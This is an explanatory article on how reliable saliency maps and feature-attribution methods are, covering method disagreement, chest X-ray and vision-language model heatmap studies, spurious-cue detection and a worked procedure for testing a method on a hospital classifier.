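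The interviewees mostly ignored the raw scores, which 24 of them thought could not be compared between methods. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues based their measures on these comparisons. Suppose a model refuses someone a loan, and two methods each list the three features that mattered most, with a plus sign for those that favoured the refusal.

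| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salary (+) | Salary (+) |
| 2 | Credit score (+) | Age (+) |
| 3 | Age (−) | Debts (+) |

Both lists contain salary and age, so the feature agreement is 2/3. Only salary has the same rank in both, so the rank agreement is 1/3. The sign agreement is also 1/3, because age counts towards the refusal in one list and against it in the other.

On photographs, how much the methods disagreed depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs, ranked the regions of a picture very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The 0.90 probably overstates how well LIME and KernelSHAP agree. Both work by hiding regions, and these regions came from outlines that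 people had drawn, so each picture had few to rank.

Some saliency methods disagree only because their scores measure different things. On tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs strongly disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the second divides the output among the features, so someone who knows which of these they want can ignore that conflict.

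### Rules of thumb

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a network that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one of the two explanations or say that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was shown and gradient times input 7.0% of the time.

About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Relying on intuition is especially risky if a model is biased, because the explanation that reveals the bias may be the one that looks wrong. One participant, however,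 treated high scores for age and race as a possible sign of biased data.

Of the 19 participants who answered a question about their own work, 14 had encountered such disagreements. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules, such as a favourite algorithm, ease of use or good documentation. Five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's often repeated figure, that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, therefore represents 12 of these 14 people. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but the sample is too small to give a good estimate of how common it is.

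A metric score isn't always enough to choose a method. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* used a metric related to insertion to score saliency maps of chest X-rays. A random mask scored 0.683, ahead of XRAI at 0.610 and Grad-CAM at 0.594. The paper advises caution with the metric because its scores conflict with how focused the maps look. The random mask's score is a good reason to distrust the metric, but a focused appearance isn't evidence that a map is faithful.

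*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them, which lets developers choose how much disagreement to accept. Users would not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Chest X-rays before 2023

Medical imaging has the best record of what happens when people adopt saliency maps before testing them. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) notes that many studies had already used the maps to justify a model's predictions or locate disease.

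*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2020) tested eight saliency methods on two collections of chest X-rays. One had outlines of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the other had boxes around signs of pneumonia. The paper checked whether the maps found the disease, changed when the network's weights were randomized, and stayed similar when another network with the same or a different design did the same task. Every method failed at least one check.

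Five of the eight methods failed the randomisation test on pneumothorax, but only two failed it on pneumonia. At least three therefore passed on pneumonia and failed on pneumothorax, so a hospital can't assume that a method that passes on one task will pass on another.

The maps also located disease less accurately than networks trained for that purpose, which is unsurprising because those networks learn from outlines or boxes and saliency methods don't. Maps that differ between two networks aren't necessarily wrong, because the networks may have learned to use different signs. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend using a detection or segmentation network instead if the only goal is to locate the disease.

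In 2022, Saporta and colleagues tested seven widely used saliency methods on ten conditions, including lung lesions and enlarged hearts. All the methods located disease less well than radiologists did, according to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM came closest but was still significantly worse than radiologists. *XBench*, a 2025 benchmark, reports that such methods are particularly weak on small or fine-grained abnormalities.

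Clinics were already using saliency maps for quality assurance when that study appeared. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of its leaders, told Eurasia Review that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". Whatever its cause, the gap between the maps and radiologists supports this, because a map that misses the lesion can't confirm the diagnosis.

Some developers now check their own system's heatmaps. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai system whose developers compared its heatmaps with radiologists' marks on 4,549 X-rays. The heatmaps found 77.9% of the lesions on average, but only 63.6% for pneumothorax. They found 83.4% of lung nodules, although on average only 13% of the heatmap's area lay on the nodule. The paper reports requiring an intersection over union of 0.5, but a heatmap with so little of its area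 on the nodule can't reach that. Either the count used a looser rule or heatmaps that missed the nodule entirely lowered the average. Most users lack even this check, which measures agreement with radiologists rather than faithfulness.

### Maps of the average patient

Researchers have since turned to vision-language models, which take an image and text and write an answer. A team led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited four of them for MICCAI 2026, a medical imaging conference. The New Indian Express lists the models as MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5.

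The team compared the models' heatmaps with regions that radiologists had marked and with anatomical templates, which show where a disease usually appears. A Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"), says that the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than the templates on typical cases. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma clearly followed the image only on atypical cases.

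Suppose that fluid lies at the bottom of the right lung in 80 of 100 X-rays. A template that always marks this spot is right 80 times without using the X-ray. A model that finds the fluid is also right on those 80, so only the other 20, the atypical cases, can show the difference. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the models used the X-rays, though the result on typical cases doesn't prove that they ignored them. Similarly, always pointing at the centre of a photograph did well in the pointing game because objects are often there.

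The models also located disease less accurately when the team removed diagnostic information, which suggests that the text guided the heatmaps. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may make the diagnosis first and then use it to place the heatmap.

MAIRA-2 had the best overlap with the marked regions, but two radiologists who looked at 124 cases rated MedGemma higher. The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap may be more useful, because a radiologist also examines the area around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends. Two radiologists are too few to show what radiologists in general prefer, but a developer who picks a model by overlap may not get the one its users would pick.

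*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports a more serious failure for MedGemma. On 637 X-rays, 3.7% of the model's attention fell inside the box around the disease. Boxes shifted to the wrong place received 4.2%, and two kinds of random box received 4.8% and 5.2%. The gap between the true and shifted boxes could be due to chance, but a map that follows the disease should have shown much more attention in the true box than in the others.

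On a second collection with exact outlines, no method for explaining the vision-language models placed more than 22% of its attribution on the disease. Ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays did clearly better than chance on the same test, so faulty outlines or scoring do not explain the low percentages.

If a model doesn't use the image, a faithful saliency map wouldn't highlight the disease. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) finds that models given only the text can be about as accurate as models that also get the X-ray, because the name of a finding helps them guess the answer. The paper tests whether a model uses the image by covering the relevant part and checking the model's answer. If the answer stays the same, a heatmap that marks the lesion would be misleading, even if its overlap score were high.

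### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

All these tests require someone to know where the disease is. An engineer who uses maps to look for shortcuts usually has no known location to check them against. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

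The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They made some of the networks faulty by adding a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every training picture of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to pictures of other classes changed its prediction to the cue's class over 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

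The table shows how closely the maps for tagged hand X-rays resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. The measure is SSIM, where 1 means the two maps are identical.

| Method | Faulty network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Every method marked the tag when the network relied on it, but the maps of sound networks also looked quite similar to the ideal map. On dog photographs, the sound network's gradient maps matched the ideal map better than the faulty network's did, with similarity scores of 0.76 and 0.71. Part of the similarity may come from the blank area around the tag, which any sparse map shares with the ideal one. But this explanation doesn't help a user who has only one network and must decide whether a highlighted tag means the network is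 faulty.

Guided backpropagation had the highest score in both columns. Someone who tested methods only on the faulty network would pick it, although it did worst on the sound network.

The methods struggled with the blurred background even when the network relied on it. Some real shortcuts are just as hard to see. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which may not appear in the image as an object that a saliency map could mark.

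The paper also compares maps for pictures without the tag, since an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may never examine a tagged picture. For three of the four methods, the maps of faulty and sound hand X-ray networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. The paper concludes that the maps wouldn't alert an engineer to the fault, but on its own scale these values mean the maps looked quite different. That difference still may not reveal the fault, because two sound networks might differ as much. The comparison needs a second sound network to show how much difference is normal.

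*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a spurious cue, but it is more hopeful. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues. Even if a statistical test can tell the two sets of explanations apart, a person still has to notice the difference and understand what it means.

Adebayo and colleagues showed 200 participants the output of a dog breed classifier and asked how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a model before. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw TCAV results, and others saw only predictions. TCAV measures how much a concept named by the user, such as "tag", affects predictions of a class. The table gives the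 median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning clearly rejected the faulty model, so the paper calls the other explanations ineffective. That is slightly too harsh on SmoothGrad. Without a warning, its maps lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. The maps seem to have made people less confident, but not enough to stop them from using a model that relied on the wrong thing.

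Researchers can also look for unsuspected cues in the training pictures. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) measure how much learning from a given training picture would change the network's error on the test picture. They then take the gradient of that measure with respect to the training picture's pixels to map which parts of it influenced the prediction. They report that this exposed planted patches that ordinary saliency maps missed. Because the final step is a gradient, usually smoothed with SmoothGrad, these maps need the same tests as any other gradient map.

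### Small changes, different maps

Saliency maps can also be unstable. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered pictures too slightly for people to notice. The predicted class stayed the same, but the saliency maps changed greatly.

A small change in one input can shift all the credit from one input to another while barely changing the output. Let f = max(a, b), with a = 0.501 and b = 0.500. The output is 0.501, and the gradient assigns all the credit to a. If b rises to 0.502, the output rises only to 0.502, but all the credit moves to b. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero shifts the credit in the same way. SHAP assigns each input about 0.25 before and after the change, so fragility depends partly on the method.

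The gradient is correct both times because the function responds only to the larger input. But it would be a mistake to assume that one map describes the model in general. A radiologist who saw the heatmap jump from one lung to the other between two nearly identical scans would have good reason to ignore both heatmaps.

A developer can also build a model to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that made biased decisions about real people but followed a harmless rule on the altered inputs, so the explanations hid the bias. Their models used tabular data, and there is no comparable record of anyone doing this with a medical imaging system.

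### False reassurance, false alarms and wasted repairs

A misleading map can reassure people about a faulty model, make them suspect a sound one, or lead them to fix something that isn't broken. Heatmaps from an X-ray system described in *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) could do any of these. Of the 116 that experts graded, 45% were centred on the disease and 27% missed it completely, mostly because they marked bright hardware such as pacemaker leads.

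The network may have learned that people with pacemakers tend to be sicker, in which case the heatmap correctly reveals a shortcut. Or the leads may stand out in the heatmap only because they stand out in the picture, as the watermark did in the experiments by Clark and colleagues. In that case, an engineer who assumed a shortcut and retrained the network on pictures without hardware would have fixed nothing. Editing the leads out and running the network again would help to show which explanation is right. The heatmaps centred on the disease are ambiguous too, because the network may have relied on something else in those pictures.

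There is strong evidence that saliency maps can give false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues knew that their sound networks didn't depend on the tag, but the maps marked it anyway. It is less clear how often such maps lead people to a wrong decision, because the participants who saw SmoothGrad maps of a sound model didn't reject it.

The best evidence that explanations can falsely reassure people comes from explanations other than saliency maps. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed in 2020 that misleading explanations could persuade people to trust a biased model, but they used written rules that they had designed to mislead. In the study with 200 participants, the saliency maps reduced trust in the faulty model. The warning they provided was not clear enough, which is a milder fault than increasing people's confidence in the model.

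The concern that misleading saliency maps lead engineers to waste effort on the wrong repairs is mostly hypothetical. Haufe's group warns against removing suppressors, and *Removing spurious features can hurt accuracy and affect groups disproportionately* (2020), by Khani and Liang, partly supports this warning by showing that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy. Neither work documents a case in which an engineer read a saliency map and made the wrong repair, with bad results. Harm to patients is also only a concern so far, because these studies measured maps, ratings and accuracy but not treatment.

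### Testing a method for one X-ray classifier

People can avoid most of these mistakes by first testing a method on a copy of their own model. For example, a hospital might have a classifier for pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. Many patients in its training images already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out. An engineer might worry that the classifier detects the drain instead of the air.

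She starts by writing down her question, which is whether the classifier's score would fall if the drain were missing. That rules out a plain gradient, which only describes the effect of tiny changes in brightness. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would be worse, because trapped air looks black on an X-ray and would get almost no credit even if the classifier relied on it.

Next she plants a cue with a known effect. She takes X-rays without drains, adds a thin bright line to 90% of those with pneumothorax and 10% of the others, and trains a copy of the classifier on them. She trains a second copy on X-rays with the line in half of each group. To know what a correct map looks like, she needs to check how the line affects each copy, and she confirms that adding it to new X-rays usually changes the first copy's answer and hardly affects the second copy's scores.

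She then computes the line's relative importance, the measure from the watermark study, where 1 is average. She does the same for an edge filter and for a network with random weights. These invented results are for two methods of different kinds.

| Map | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that relies on the line | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Copy that ignores the line | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Network with random weights | 4.1 | 1.1 |
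| Edge filter, for comparison | 4.4 | 4.4 |

If she had tested only the copy that relies on the line, she would have chosen method A. But method A marks the line almost as strongly when the network ignores it or has learned nothing, and an edge filter marks it about as well. Method B marks the line strongly only when the network relies on it. She would have learned less by comparing two closely related methods, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, because they tend to agree even when both are wrong.

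She also plants a slight blur to test whether method B can reveal a cue that has no clear outline. If the method can't, she should not take a clean map as proof that the classifier has no shortcuts.

The last test is on the people who will use the maps. Suh and colleagues found that only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI reported this step. The hospital asks radiologists to decide whether to accept each copy, without mentioning the line. Suppose 6 of 20 radiologists reject the faulty copy when they see only predictions, and 4 of 20 reject the sound one. With maps, 14 of 20 reject the faulty copy and 12 of 20 reject the sound one, so the maps have made the radiologists more suspicious without helping them tell the two copies apart.

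If method B also passes this test, the engineer can use it on the real classifier. When the method marks a drain, she still needs to edit the drain out of the picture and check whether the classifier's score falls, because the real classifier may work differently from the copies she trained.

She can record the results on a saliency card, a standard form of documentation that Boggust and colleagues proposed in 2023. The card describes how a method works, which settings it needs and how it did in tests, so that users don't have to rely on its popularity alone. Another hospital could read on the card that method A marks bright lines regardless of what the network learned. That hospital would still have to repeat the planted test with its own classifier, since the methods that Arun and colleagues tested did not give consistent results even across two kinds of chest X-ray.
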